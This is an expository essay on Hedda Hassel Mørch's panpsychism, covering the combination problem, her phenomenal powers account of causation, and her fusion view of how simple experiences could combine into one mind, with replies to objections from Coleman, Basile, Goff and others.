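# Hedda Hassel Mørch on how simple experiences could combine into one mind

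## The combination problem and the phenomenal powers view

Panpsychism is the view that every basic and properly unified physical thing has some form of experience. On this view, there is something it is like to be an electron, as there is something it is like to be a bat or a person, though the electron's experience is presumably very simple. On most versions, the particles in a table have experiences but the table itself does not, much as a society has no mind beyond the minds of its members. The doctrine is ancient, and in recent decades philosophers such as David Chalmers and Galen Strawson have revived it as an answer to the mind–body problem, the problem of how consciousness fits into the physical world.

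The hardest problem for panpsychism is the combination problem, which is to explain how the simple experiences of many particles could yield the one rich experience of a human being. The Norwegian philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch answers that simple experiences jointly cause a larger one that replaces them, a process she calls fusion. She also defends the phenomenal powers view, an account of causation on which experiences bring about their effects because of how they feel.

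### Why anyone would be a panpsychist

Physicalists hold that the facts described by the physical sciences fix everything about the mind. But experience does not seem to follow from those facts. One can apparently conceive of a zombie, a perfect physical duplicate of a person with no experience. Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, knows every physical fact about colour vision and still seems to learn something when she first sees red. If no amount of physical information would close this gap, experience looks like something beyond the physical facts. Some physicalists accept the gap and attribute it to the peculiar way our concepts of experience work, but panpsychists think this and other physicalist replies fail.

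Dualists accept that experience is something beyond the physical, but they then have trouble explaining how it affects the body. As far as anyone can tell, every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If nerves and muscles fully account for a hand's jerking away from a flame, then a non-physical pain either has no effect on the movement or is a second complete cause of it every time someone gets burned.

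Russellian panpsychism takes its name from Bertrand Russell, who argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics describes only structure. (Russell himself came to hold a related view, that the basic stuff is neither mental nor physical.) Physics describes charge by how charged things attract and repel one another, and mass by how things resist acceleration, but it leaves open what those things are in themselves. Russellian panpsychists add that structure needs something to realize it, and that the only non-structural properties we know are phenomenal properties, or what an experience is like for whoever has it. So they propose that experience is the intrinsic nature of the things physics describes.

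In her doctoral thesis, *Panpsychism and Causation*, Mørch (2014) explains how this avoids both problems. Experience doesn't have to be derived from structure, because structure depends on experience. It also doesn't have to intervene in a closed physical order, because it realizes the causes in that order. Torin Alter and Yujin Nagasawa compare the situation to a job market in which the vacancy is for something to ground the structure physics describes, and consciousness is the job seeker.

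The hidden nature of matter might be something no human could conceive, and Mørch grants that it is hard to see how anyone could prove otherwise. She relies instead on the methodological rule that we should not settle for unknowable natures while a positive candidate is available. This rule favours panpsychism only if its candidate, experience, can fill that role, which the combination problem calls into question.

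### James's hundred feelings

William James described the combination problem in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He argued that if twelve men each thought hard about one word of a sentence, there would be no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere. Similarly, however closely a hundred feelings were packed together, each would stay "shut in its own skin, windowless", and ignorant of the rest. If a consciousness of the whole group did appear, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling and "a totally new fact". The original hundred might trigger its creation by some "curious physical law", but nobody could deduce it from them.

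In current terms, the hundred feelings are microexperiences, the experiences of particles, and the hundred-and-first is a macroexperience, the complex experience of a human or animal. The subjects that have them are called microsubjects and macrosubjects. Constitutive panpsychists hold that a macroexperience is nothing over and above microexperiences related in the right way, just as a heap is nothing over and above its grains. Emergent panpsychists hold that microexperiences produce a new macroexperience that can't be derived from them. Both positions face some of the same problems as the views panpsychism was meant to replace.

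Constitutive panpsychism faces an explanatory gap between microexperience and macroexperience, much like the physicalist's gap between the physical and experience. Philip Goff, in *Why Panpsychism doesn’t Help Us Explain Consciousness*, argues that we can conceive of a world with the same physical properties and microexperiences as ours but no macroexperience. In that world, the particles in your body would have experiences but you would have none. Chalmers adapts the Mary argument in a similar way. His Mary learns in her room what every kind of particle experiences, from quarks to photons, and it still seems that she would not know what seeing red is like. A panpsychist who used zombies and Mary against physicalism can hardly dismiss these versions. However, we understand physical properties fairly well and know almost nothing about what microexperiences are like, so perhaps the gap would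 close if we knew more about them or about some unknown relation that bonds them. But Mørch points out that the panpsychist who says this is appealing to unknown natures after all.

Constitutive panpsychism also threatens to leave the whole mind without a causal role. Many philosophers accept microphysical causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient cause at the level of basic physics. Jaegwon Kim used this kind of reasoning against physicalists, arguing that if the particles in a brain do all the causing, the brain's mental states seem to do none. William Seager applies it to panpsychism. If microexperiences have causal powers of their own, and my decision to raise an arm is nothing over and above a multitude of them, then the microexperiences, not my decision, cause the arm to rise. Some philosophers regard this exclusion problem as a pseudo-problem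 for both physicalists and panpsychists.

Emergent panpsychists need not derive macroexperience from microexperiences, but they do need to explain why the new experience appears. Otherwise they face radical emergence, in which nothing we can grasp in the base explains what emerges from it. Strawson, attacking physicalists who let experience arise from wholly unexperiencing matter, called such emergence "a miracle every time it occurs". He finds the emergence of experience from experience less objectionable. He may be right, but Mørch objects that this is not much of an answer without an account of what it is about microexperiences that produces macroexperience. And if macroexperience is something new while basic physics is causally closed, then, as in dualism, it either has no effects or causes only what physical causes already bring about.

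Mørch concludes that a solution must show that combination is not demonstrably impossible, and must account for it without recreating close analogues of the problems that panpsychism was supposed to avoid. The first requirement matters because Pierfrancesco Basile argues that constitutive combination is contradictory. If an experience just is how it feels, and how it feels depends on the other experiences in the same mind, then no experience that one of my neurons has can also be part of my mind. In my mind it would occur with different experiences, feel different, and so be a different experience.

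A solution must not bring back the old problems, because in philosophy of mind people take panpsychism seriously only because it seems to escape them. A solution could meet this demand and still leave much unexplained, provided the remaining difficulty is of a new kind. Mørch defends this lenient standard on the grounds that we cannot yet tell whether two unlike problems are equally hard, whereas close analogues are probably either both solvable or both unsolvable.

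Mørch's own solution takes up a possibility James mentioned in passing, that the hundred feelings cause the new one. Effects are distinct from their causes, yet we routinely explain them by their causes, so a gap between microexperience and macroexperience would not by itself be an objection. But if causation is only one kind of thing regularly following another, the hundred-and-first feeling remains as inexplicable as James said it was.

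### Pain and what it makes us do

David Hume thought we observe only regular succession. When one billiard ball strikes another, the second rolls away, but we can conceive of it staying where it is. Hume assumed that whatever we can conceive is possible, so nothing we observe in the collision necessitates the motion. In *Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch accepts this about billiard balls but not about experience. On the phenomenal powers view, phenomenal properties necessitate their effects because of how they feel. Pain makes whoever has it try to avoid it because it feels bad, and no outside law of nature is needed to connect the pain with the attempt to avoid it.

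The claimed effect of pain is trying to avoid it, which is a mental event and may not succeed. Pain necessarily has this effect when no other motive interferes, so people who clean wounds despite the sting, and masochists who seek out certain pains for the excitement that comes with them, are not counterexamples. "Pain" here means a feeling. If it meant "whatever state makes creatures avoid it", the connection between pain and avoidance would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing about causation from it.

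Mørch claims that you cannot imagine a toothache that makes someone seek more of it purely through how it feels, though you may be able to imagine one that seeking happens to follow, or one with no effects at all. Her claim is therefore conditional on the assumption that pain necessitates some effect through how it feels. That assumption alone does not explain why the toothache is inconceivable. If we grant that a billiard ball has some causal power, we can still conceive of that power being to pass through other balls. Mørch draws this contrast in *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*.

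The feeling also seems to allow prediction without induction, that is, without generalizing from repeated cases. In Mørch's thought experiment, Maya was born unable to feel pain and grew up so secluded that she knows "pain" only as the name of some bodily state. One day her condition goes away and she feels pain. Given the same assumption, she could apparently tell at once that she and everyone else will try to avoid it. Suppose she grabs an electrified wire out of passionate curiosity and holds on until the current stops. Although she never observes herself trying to get away, she could still infer that she would have tried if she had not been so curious. Observing a single physical sequence would not give such knowledge, because the observer could not tell which later events were effects or whether something had interfered.

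Explanation follows the same pattern. People avoid pain because of how it feels. This explanation involves no law, and there is no further question of why pain feels that way, since a feeling without that quality would not be pain. Explanations in physics, by contrast, end in basic laws that have no further explanation.

Mørch builds two arguments on these observations. The more cautious one goes as follows:

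1. Assume that pain necessitates some effect by how it feels. Then any effect other than avoidance is inconceivable, and the feeling alone lets us predict and explain the avoidance.
2. If so, we can conceive positively, in concrete detail, of how a feeling could be a causal power.
3. If we can conceive of this positively, some feelings actually are causal powers.
4. So some feelings are causal powers.

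The argument depends most on step 3, because it moves from "could be" to "is". Mørch defends this step in two ways. First, many philosophers hold that without causal powers the regularity of the world would be a gigantic coincidence. A standing objection to causal powers is that nobody can say what one would be like, but if pain is an example, it answers that objection. Second, pain appears to make us act, and we should trust appearances unless we have reason not to. Neither defense will persuade a philosopher who accepts unexplained regularities and finds no such appearance.

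The bolder argument drops the assumption. Its first premise is that an ideal reasoner would find it inconceivable for pain to have any other effect, or none. Its second is that whatever an ideal reasoner finds inconceivable is impossible. The second premise is fairly secure, but the first is hard to check because remembered pain may be too faint and strong present pain is too distracting.

A separate argument for the phenomenal powers view starts from the way our feelings fit our behaviour. It seems that pain might have driven us toward its sources, or made us dance, and life would then have been miserable and rather absurd. For those who believe in a benevolent God, God would explain the harmony. A multitude of universes with different laws would not explain it, because creatures who chased pain could also exist and wonder about their behaviour. But if feelings necessitate their effects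 by how they feel, we would expect pain to cause avoidance. In *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch takes up the related puzzle of why pain accompanies burning and suffocation while pleasure accompanies eating. Evolution can favour creatures that hurt when they burn only if hurting affects their behaviour in the right way. The harmony argument also needs the principle that trying to do something tends to produce that action. Unless that principle has a deeper source, some of the harmony stays unexplained.

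### Hume's doubt, and pain that does not hurt

Hume looked for causal power in the mind, specifically in the will, but objected that we can conceive of willing an action that then fails to occur. In *The Argument for Panpsychism from Experience of Causation*, Mørch (2019) concedes this point. She locates the necessary connection one step earlier, between the motive and trying to act, a link Hume did not examine.

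Hume also argued that we mistake habit for necessity, because we have seen avoidance follow pain so often that we expect it to. Mørch replies that habits, and even inborn expectations, do not make the alternatives inconceivable. Small children seem to expect that objects cannot act on each other at a distance, yet anyone can imagine them doing so. She allows that such an expectation could explain our confidence about Maya, whose case is hardly open to experiment. The prediction argument is therefore weaker than the argument from inconceivability.

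How far these arguments answer Hume depends on how we interpret him. If he held that every meaningful idea derives from experience, the cautious argument is circular, because its opening assumption already uses the idea of necessitation, and only the bolder argument answers him. If he held merely that we have no positive conception of anything that could serve as a power, the cautious argument is enough.

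Pain asymbolia poses a more concrete difficulty. Patients with this disorder report pain that "doesn't hurt" and feel no inclination to avoid it. Mørch follows the philosopher Nikola Grahek, who concludes that ordinary pain combines a sensation with a feeling of unpleasantness, which is missing in asymbolia. She compares this to flavour, which seems to be a single experience until a cold takes away the sense of smell. Her claim should therefore cover only pain that includes the unpleasantness. If we can identify unpleasantness by how it feels, this restriction doesn't just define the relevant pain as "the kind of pain people avoid". This reply is about as strong as the reports Grahek cites of the reverse condition, in which patients felt only unpleasantness and could not describe it further.

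Goff raises a more general worry, that introspection does not seem to reveal conscious states as essentially causal. He has also suggested that pursuing pain for its own sake strikes us as impossible only because it would be deeply irrational. Mørch answers that even if we suppose nothing is good or bad, pain included, it is no easier to conceive of pain driving someone toward it through its feel alone. This seems a fair reply to the charge of confusing the irrational with the impossible, but it will not persuade a reader who introspects and finds only a feeling followed by an urge.

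### From powers to panpsychism

Mørch uses the view to argue for panpsychism from three premises: all physical things have causal powers, mental powers are the only ones we can positively conceive of, and the powers of physical things are not beyond our conception. She concludes that all physical things have mental properties. Leibniz, Schopenhauer and James made similar arguments. Hume saw that the reasoning led to this conclusion and took that as a reason to distrust our experience of power, since inanimate matter "is not capable of this sentiment".

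Each premise is open to attack. Even if pain has a power, concluding that electrons have powers too requires the further assumption that all causation is of one kind. It is also unclear whether all experiences have powers as pain does. Seeing blue does not obviously make anyone do anything, and Mørch can only suggest that its power is too weak to notice, that it produces beliefs, or that it works only together with beliefs. A critic might also try to abstract a non-mental conception of power from the mental one. Mørch replies that if we take the feeling away from pain, nothing is left that would make it inconceivable for pain not to cause avoidance.

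The remaining objection is that physical powers have a nature we cannot know. Mørch again replies that we shouldn't reject a theory just because there might be a better one that no human could grasp. Nobody gives up general relativity for that reason. The analogy is imperfect because general relativity has passed tests of its own and panpsychism has not.

In *Does Dispositionalism Entail Panpsychism?*, Mørch explains how the argument closes a gap in the Russellian case for panpsychism. Dispositionalists agree that physics describes only what things do, but they hold that powers are basic and need no further nature behind them. If they are right, there is no such nature for consciousness to provide. But if the only powers we can conceive of are felt ones, dispositionalism also leads to panpsychism.

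It is unclear whether one can hold both arguments together, because the Russellian treats experience as a quality underlying what things do, while the argument from causation treats it as a power. Mørch at first proposed that quality and power are identical. Dondoni (2021), in *Towards a Unitary Case for Russellian Panpsychism*, objects that this identity view coincides with dispositionalism, and would rather treat properties as compounds of quality and power, though this leads to a mild epiphenomenalism (the view that experience has no effects). In Mørch's later account, the quality grounds the power. Pain, for example, repels because of how it feels, but nobody could infer the feeling from the repelling. This account fits the example better than the identity view does, and it seems to escape an objection aimed at that view.

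The phenomenal powers view does not by itself explain how mental effort leads to bodily movement. Mørch expects Russellian panpsychism to help, since it holds that physical properties just are relations between experiences. This limit matters less for the combination problem, because combination requires only that experiences produce another experience. But James's hundred feelings each belong to a different subject, unlike a pain and the effort it prompts, which belong to the same one.

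## Fusion: how several experiences could cause one

In her thesis, Mørch gives fusion its own account of causation instead of applying the phenomenal powers view, on which two simple experiences would produce a larger one because of how they feel. She sets the powers view aside because it concerns causes and effects within one subject, whereas in fusion the causes belong to several subjects and the effect to another. One could accept her account of fusion while rejecting everything she says about pain.

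Before Mørch's thesis, Seager (2010) proposed in *Panpsychism, Aggregation and Combinatorial Infusion* that simple minds lose their identity as they fuse into a larger one, which has extent but no parts. His physical model is the classical black hole, which retains only the mass, electric charge and angular momentum of the matter that formed it. Real black holes are probably more complicated, but Seager needs only a coherent model. Because the simple minds no longer exist after fusing, they cannot compete with the new mind as causes of the same effects.

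Mørch adopts this picture but thinks it leaves out the main thing, which is how the nature of small minds lets them produce a large one. The model may show that fusion involves no formal contradiction, but we understand how black holes form only through laws of nature that themselves have no explanation.

### Causes that turn into their effects

If effects follow causes for no reason, consciousness arising from mindless matter is no stranger than any other effect. Strawson and others are led to panpsychism by the argument that mind cannot arise from mindless matter. This argument therefore works only if we understand ordinary causation at least a little. Mørch does not try to prove that we do. If we don't, she says, panpsychists lose one of their arguments, but emergent panpsychism also loses one of its worst problems. She asks only what our understanding would consist in if we have any.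 It can't consist only in fitting events under simple, general laws, because the argument was that mind arising from mindless matter would be baffling however regularly it happened.

Mørch takes her answer from Aristotle's account of change. Parmenides had argued that change is impossible because a new state would have to come from what it is not, and so from nothing. Aristotle replied that in every change some matter persists and takes on a new form, as when a seed becomes a tree. Mørch calls her version the hylomorphic account, from the Greek words for matter and form. "Matter" here means whatever basic stuff underlies a change, physical or not, and "form" means any particular way that stuff can be. On this account, a cause produces its effect by turning into it, wholly or in part.

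Causation in this sense has three marks. Cause and effect consist of the same basic kind of stuff, and the quantity of that stuff stays the same. Their forms also tend to lie on a continuum, so that the first could in principle change into the second by small steps, as when a goldsmith works a lump of gold into a coin. Radical emergence lacks all three marks. A non-physical God who made a physical world would add a new kind of stuff, and a perpetual motion machine that generated energy would add more of an existing kind. In both cases the new stuff would have to appear in a jump, because there is no intermediate stage between not existing and existing. Mørch treats the third mark as weaker than the others, since a jump is a reason to suspect radical emergence but sometimes has another explanation.

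In physics, the stuff would be energy, or something of which energy is an aspect. Mørch thinks transfers of energy underlie all causal relations, even when the cause does not turn into the effect. Smoking does not turn into cancer, for example, but smoke particles pass some of their energy to lung cells. One apparent exception is that an electron changes energy level without passing through the levels between, but she argues that quantum theory leaves open whether its movement is continuous. The Big Bang would be a real exception, a case of radical emergence, if nothing came before it.

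On this account, we can see how a cause could produce an effect, because it supplies the stuff the effect is made of. We can't see why the stuff takes this particular form, but we can predict that the effect will contain the same kind of stuff in the same amount. Mørch suggests that physicists already reason this way. When energy seemed to go missing in certain processes, Wolfgang Pauli posited an unobserved particle in 1930 rather than give up conservation of energy, and physicists detected the particle, now called the neutrino, in 1956.

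This understanding is modest, but Mørch claims only that causation is *partly* intelligible, which is enough to distinguish it from radical emergence. This account also identifies the physicalist's problem quite well. Consciousness does not seem to be physical stuff in a new arrangement, and starting with only a trace of it does not help. William James compared this move to a girl in a novel excusing her illegitimate baby by saying it was very small.

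### Experience as the stuff of minds

A panpsychist can take the basic stuff to be experience itself, and particular experiences to be forms of it. We already think of experience in this general way when we grant that there is something it is like to be a bat without having any idea what it is like. The fundamental forms are whole experiential fields, each of which is everything one subject experiences at a moment. We divide a field into colours, sounds and moods afterwards, and where we draw the lines depends partly on our concepts. Some cultures, for example, do not distinguish blue from green. But the number of fields seems to be a plain matter of fact.

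Subjects pose a problem for fusion. We usually think of a subject as the thing that has experiences and stays the same while they change. This makes a subject seem like stuff rather than form, so a new subject would be new stuff, and fusion would again involve radical emergence. Mørch avoids this by adopting Strawson's view that a subject is identical with its experience. Strawson uses this identity to explain why there is never an experience without a subject, or a subject without an experience.

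It follows that a subject lasts only as long as an experience, which Strawson guesses is about two seconds at most in humans. An ordinary person must then be a chain of such subjects, linked by similarity and causation, much as Derek Parfit held. Many readers will find this hard to accept. Mørch argues that the view is coherent, fits what we find in introspection, and makes combination possible, but she does not offer an independent proof of it. She counts it as progress if panpsychists end up with new problems about the self in place of the old ones about consciousness.

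Suppose one stream of experience consists only of red and another only of blue. In fusion, they jointly cause a single field in which red shades through purple into blue. The colours are only for illustration. Mørch thinks that particles, if we can speculate about them at all, more likely feel something like comfort and discomfort. The new experience resembles both of the old ones and depends causally on both. The old ones are gone, or at least greatly diminished, because if they had continued unchanged beside the new one, extra experience would have come from nowhere. Mørch borrows Pierfrancesco Basile's comparison that experiences combine like rivers in a sea, which contribute only their water, rather than like bricks in a wall, which keep their shape. The process can also run backwards, as it would when a person dies.

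### Coleman's fight to the death

Shani and Williams (2025), in *The incoherence challenge for subject combination*, distinguish two readings of the combination problem. The first is that nobody could deduce macroexperience from microexperience, and the second is that the idea of subjects combining is incoherent. Mørch concedes the first point, since effects generally aren't deducible from their causes, but she still has to answer the charge of incoherence.

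In *The Real Combination Problem* (2013), the philosopher Sam Coleman argues that if two subjects go into a combination and both remain, there are still two points of view and nothing has combined. If there is only one subject afterwards, one or both of the originals must have ceased to exist, which he calls "not combination but a fight to the death".

Mørch replies with a case of Parfit's in which someone can disconnect the two halves of their brain at will. Each half works on its own part of a long calculation, unaware of the other. When the halves reconnect, the person remembers doing both parts. Two streams of experience have become one, and it seems wrong to say that either thinker died. If subjects last only a moment, then surviving means having a successor that continues one's experience in the right way, and two subjects can share a successor. Particles presumably have no memories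 to pass on, so Mørch has to assume that some other similarity links them to their successor.

Her later writing makes this reply harder to rely on. In an essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Is Everyone the Same Person?* (2025), she imagines taking a pill that erases your memories, goals and personality, followed by surgery without anaesthetic. Most of us would still dread the pain as our own, which suggests that psychological links are not what survival consists in. She then considers two alternatives. Perhaps there is no lasting self, or perhaps all conscious beings share one. The thesis already hinted at the second, since the only thing that persists through every change is experience as such, and that is the same everywhere. (Mørch (2024), in *Does Panpsychism Mean that "We Are All One"?*, asks whether panpsychism would make egoism irrational for this reason.)

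Both alternatives weaken Coleman's argument. If there are no lasting selves, a simple subject that fuses loses only what it would have lost a moment later anyway, and if there is only one self, there are no separate selves to conflict. But anyone who still believes in separate, lasting subjects has reason to think that Coleman is right.

### Sharing an experience

Basile's argument that combination is contradictory relies on the way experiences in one mind affect how each other feels. He suggests that coffee tastes different in Naples than in Edinburgh because the rest of the experience is different. But the contradiction arises only if a neuron and the person it belongs to have the very same experience. In fusion they never do, because the neuron's experience has ended by the time the person's begins.

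So Mørch can accept all of Basile's reasoning, and at first she welcomed it, but she has since become more doubtful. Barry Dainton had collected many examples of one experience influencing another, such as the way watching a speaker's lips can change the syllable we hear, but he argued that these do not show that every experience necessarily depends on every other in the same mind. In *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap*, Mørch (2025) agrees that such strong holism is open to doubt and offers a different argument for Basile's conclusion, building on work by Gregory Miller.

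If a subject is just a bundle of experiences, those experiences must be unified with each other and with no others, or the bundle would include those others too. Suppose experiences A, B and C make up one subject, while A and B alone make up another. The two subjects cannot both exist, because A and B would have to be unified with C in the first and not unified with C in the second.

One could avoid this by positing a second kind of unity, but Mørch objects that we know of only one. One could also drop the requirement that the bundle be isolated from everything else, as Luke Roelofs does. My visual experience would then be a subject in its own right inside me. Mørch finds this conceivable, but nothing about my visual experience seems to require it. By contrast, it seems inconceivable that a unified and isolated bundle would have no subject.

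This argument is better than Basile's, at least for those who accept the bundle view, because it doesn't rely on the example of how coffee tastes in Naples. It supports fusion only indirectly. Philosophers who think subjects are distinct from their experiences can avoid the contradiction, though Mørch regards such subjects as unnecessary. She also notes that constitutive panpsychists could adopt their own rule to prevent minds from overlapping.

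### Two experiences into one

The remaining question is whether fusion has the three marks of causation. The cause and the effect both consist of experience, so they are made of the same kind of stuff. As for quantity, Mørch assumes that a rich experience contains more of this stuff than a simple one, so a human experience contains more than an insect's, and an insect's more than an electron's. She then considers three models of how two streams might become one. The numbers here are only illustrative, because she uses circles of different sizes and experience has no known unit.

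| Model | Amounts in the streams | Total | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 1 + 1, then 2 | Stays at 2 | Two simple experiences give way at once to one that is twice as rich |
| Gradual | 1 + 1, then 1.5 + 1.5, then 1.9 + 1.9, then 2 | Rises to 3.8, then falls to 2 | None to speak of |
| Asymmetric | 1 + 1, then 1.5 + 0.5, then 1.9 + 0.1, then 2 | Stays at 2 | The weaker stream goes from faint experience to none |

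In the gradual model, the streams grow richer and more alike until they are almost identical, and then merge smoothly. Mørch rejects this model because the added experience comes from nowhere and then vanishes. Drawing it from other parts of a larger system would only move the problem there. The other two models conserve the total amount of experience, but both involve a jump, and a jump is supposed to make us suspect radical emergence.

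Mørch replies that experience comes in whole units. Any single transition in the sudden or asymmetric model could have been gradual, because there are possible experiences in between. But the transitions can't all be gradual together, because there is no stage with one and a half fields between two and one. The jump is in the number of fields, and Mørch sees no reason why this number must stay constant. (Leibniz in effect thought it must, since he held that simple minds never perish.) In a later handout, *The fusion view of mental combination (and how IIT can help)*, Mørch compares the unity of consciousness to energy, which comes in quanta, and to water, which comes in droplets.

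The assumption that subjects come in whole units can be disputed. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue that on a wide range of naturalistic views, the number of subjects need not be a definite whole number, so there might be 7/8 of a subject, or 1.34 subjects. This could help the case for fusion, because two subjects could then become one by degrees. But it would weaken the case for panpsychism, which relies on the claim that consciousness cannot arise gradually from nothing.

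The lack of any measure of experience is more worrying. Mørch says she is not sure how to make the notion of quantity more precise, yet her whole reply depends on it. If we ignore conservation, the asymmetric model contains the same step from experience to no experience that she finds so troubling in physicalism. In the red and blue example, the combined field includes purple, which was in neither of the original experiences. Without a measure, she can only assume that this field contains exactly as much experience as the two simple ones did, and not slightly more.

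### Chocolate, wine and the palette

Colin McGinn objects that panpsychists cannot get the variety of human experience from a few basic kinds, because you cannot derive pains from colours, or emotions from thoughts. There are only a few types of fundamental particle, so there should be only a few basic kinds of experience. Mørch can say that the richer qualities are effects of the simpler ones, and that effects need not be derivable from their causes. But continuity matters here too, because if there were no possible experiences between, say, sight and smell, these might look like different kinds of stuff, and the appearance of a new kind would again be radical emergence.

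Mørch argues that the apparent gaps between kinds of experience are only gaps in our imagination. We can rarely imagine a kind of experience before we have had it, and we are sometimes unsure whether we are hearing or feeling a deep bass note, an example she takes from Coleman. Charles Peirce thought that all feelings were perhaps once connected, as colours still are, and that the development of the human mind extinguished most of those in between. That may be so, but the step from hearing a bass note to feeling it is small compared with the distance from whatever an electron feels to the experience of following an argument. Mørch also considers a fallback view, on which the qualities form separate groups but are still forms of one stuff, though she admits that it isn't clear what would explain the gaps.

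Blending is a more familiar case of new qualities arising from old ones. Coleman's examples in *Mental Chemistry* (2012) are colours on a canvas, which alter one another's character, and red wine with roast beef. He holds that the flavours make up the blend, whose quality is the "logical product" of theirs, whereas Mørch thinks the flavours cause the blend. Someone who had tasted only sugar and unsweetened cocoa could not work out the taste of chocolate, and someone who had seen only yellow and blue could not work out green. If a blend's quality cannot be worked out from its ingredients, then blending looks more like causation than composition, and it seems intelligible to us because the result so clearly resembles the ingredients.

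Mørch seems to have the stronger argument here, at least if she is right about chocolate. But the flavors of wine and beef blend in one person's experience, so they only show how qualities might merge within a single mind. Fusion requires more, because the experiences that fuse start out in different minds.

### How the two accounts of causation fit together

At the end of her thesis, Mørch asks how the phenomenal powers view relates to fusion. She holds that we fully understand why pain prompts an effort to avoid it within a single subject, and that we partly understand how one thing can turn into another between subjects. In her view subjects last only a moment, so the second account applies even when you try to picture a face and succeed, because the effort and the picture belong to successive subjects.

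Momentary subjects also put some strain on the first account, because a pain and the effort it prompts must fit into a single brief experience. Mørch answers that a brief experience still takes time, and that causes can coincide with their effects anyway, as in Kant's example of a stove that warms a room while it is hot. Hume also requires a cause to be distinct from its effect, which is awkward if both are aspects of one field. She replies that they are distinct as aspects, or in how we conceive of them, even though they cannot exist separately. This seems enough for a necessary connection, but a strict Humean would say that the connection is no longer causal.

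In both accounts, cause and effect are joined by something they share, a single subject in one account and a single kind of stuff in the other. Mørch suggests that we might reach the second account by abstracting from the first, which would give a unified theory, but she says she is not confident of any specific deduction.

In the handout, Mørch writes that fusion happens according to a fundamental law "(or power)". If it is a law, the small experiences are again a signal for creating a new one, as James said, though now they also supply its material. If it is a power like that of pain, something about how the small experiences feel should make them fuse. But pain makes us avoid things, and nothing about how it feels suggests that it tends to merge with someone else's pain. Neither option by itself explains why particles in a brain should fuse when those in a table do not.

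## What a combined mind does and which systems form one

The main objection from physics to fusion, which Mørch states herself, is that nothing in the brain appears to fuse. On her view, the particles in a conscious brain have lost their separate experiences. If experience is the intrinsic nature behind what physical things do, this change in experience should change what the particles do. But an electron in a neuron seems to follow the same laws as an electron in a rock, and there is no sign of quantum entanglement confined to the brain or of basic laws of biology beyond those of physics.

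Mørch offers two replies in her thesis, and which one she needs depends on whether microphysical causal closure is true. This is the principle that every physical event has a sufficient cause in basic physics. The weaker principle of physical causal closure requires only a sufficient physical cause, which might be a whole cell or brain. If the stronger principle is true, someone who had studied particles only in simple, isolated conditions could in principle predict what they do inside an organism.

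### The same behaviour from different experiences

If the stronger principle is true, the particles in a brain move exactly as they would have had their experiences never fused, so the macroexperience seems to cause nothing. Mørch replies, like Seager, that the macroexperience causes all of this movement, because the microexperiences no longer exist to compete with it as causes.

Mørch admits that some redundancy remains, since the microexperiences would have produced the same movements if they had stayed separate. But they could have stayed separate only if the laws of nature were different. The main drawback is that the actual laws are odd. A tiny subject realizes an electron's behaviour outside the brain, while part of a large subject realizes exactly the same behaviour inside it, and no physical measurement could detect the difference.

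For the red and blue experiences that fuse into one field, this may not be too surprising, because the new experience resembles the old ones. Pain and pleasure are a harder case. Pain on its own repels and pleasure attracts, but someone who feels both may be unable to decide. Mørch suggests that such feelings might fuse only when fusing makes no difference to behaviour. For example, if one particle in pain pushes an object away while another, feeling pleasure, pulls it closer with equal strength, the object doesn't move. It would still not move if the two particles fused into one undecided subject.

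This is ingenious, but something similar would have to hold for every fusion in every brain. The phenomenal powers view makes that harder to accept. Laws that simply attached effects to experiences could attach the same effects to fused and unfused ones. But on this view the effects follow from the feelings themselves, so the perfect match between the effects of one mind and those of countless particles is either a coincidence or the result of an unexplained restriction on fusion.

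### If wholes behave in new ways

The second reply gives up microphysical causal closure. Particles might have dispositions that stay latent in the laboratory and manifest only in complex wholes such as cells. The known laws of physics would still hold for particles in simple surroundings. Energy conservation would hold everywhere, but it allows further laws about wholes.

Particles would then start to behave differently when a new experience replaced their old ones, and this change would be the physical counterpart that fusion needs to meet the objection. Constitutive panpsychists would struggle to explain the change, because they hold that the underlying experiences remain the same.

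On the phenomenal powers view, motives felt together can lead to different actions from motives felt apart. For example, pain and pleasure felt together can produce indecision. In the same way, particles in an emergent whole would act differently from a mere collection of particles. Mørch's fused experiences have parts, such as colours and thoughts, although these depend on the whole. So unlike Seager, she does not need to find anything like a black hole in the brain, only particles that behave slightly differently there.

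Mørch argues that the evidence leaves this possibility open. Conservation of energy counts against a mind that adds energy to the body, but not against irreducible laws governing cells. Biologists explain organisms by the interactions of their parts, but they have not derived how those parts behave from basic physics. The philosopher Carl Hoefer answers that quantum mechanics has proved correct wherever anyone can check, and that the structure of the hydrogen atom follows exactly from its central equation. Mørch replies that such successes may show only that nothing new emerges in atoms and molecules.

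Her positive evidence comes from cell biology. Boogerd and colleagues (2005) examined a metabolic pathway, a network of chemical reactions in a cell, and a smaller system of enzymes within it. They argued that the enzyme system sometimes behaves in a qualitatively different way inside the pathway than it does alone. If so, nobody could predict what the whole pathway does by studying simpler systems. In conversation with Mørch, Chalmers objected that the behaviour might be unpredictable from biochemistry but still predictable from microphysics. Ruling this out would require a complete microphysical description of the pathway, which nobody can obtain.

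Chalmers's objection seems right. A pendulum hung from another pendulum swings in ways it never does alone, yet the same mechanics covers both cases. So parts behaving differently in combination is weak evidence of new basic laws. Mørch presents the case as controversial, and her 2022 handout lists the absence of irreducible biological and chemical laws as part of the problem for fusion. She must therefore rely mainly on the first reply, with its odd laws.

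### Whether anyone is left to act

Mørch thinks the odd laws are worth accepting because the more elegant theories cannot accommodate agency. Constitutive panpsychists can say that my decision moves my arm because the microexperiences that make up the decision move it. She objects that, on this view, I do not move my arm.

Mørch takes this objection from the philosopher Terence Horgan, who calls it the agent-exclusion problem. When I act, I experience the action as coming from me, not as the effect of states inside me. In an example of Donald Davidson's, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and realizes that he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His mental states caused this, but he did not perform the act of letting go. Mørch argues that if a multitude of small experiences produced everything we do, all our actions would be like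 this. Helen Steward makes a related point. A washing machine really does wash clothes, even though its activity is just the activity of its parts, whereas we take ourselves to be in charge of our parts.

In fusion, the agent is the whole experience, which has no parts more basic than itself that could act in its place. A motive has effects only as an aspect of that whole. This agent lasts no longer than a moment of experience, and Mørch grants that this will not satisfy everyone.

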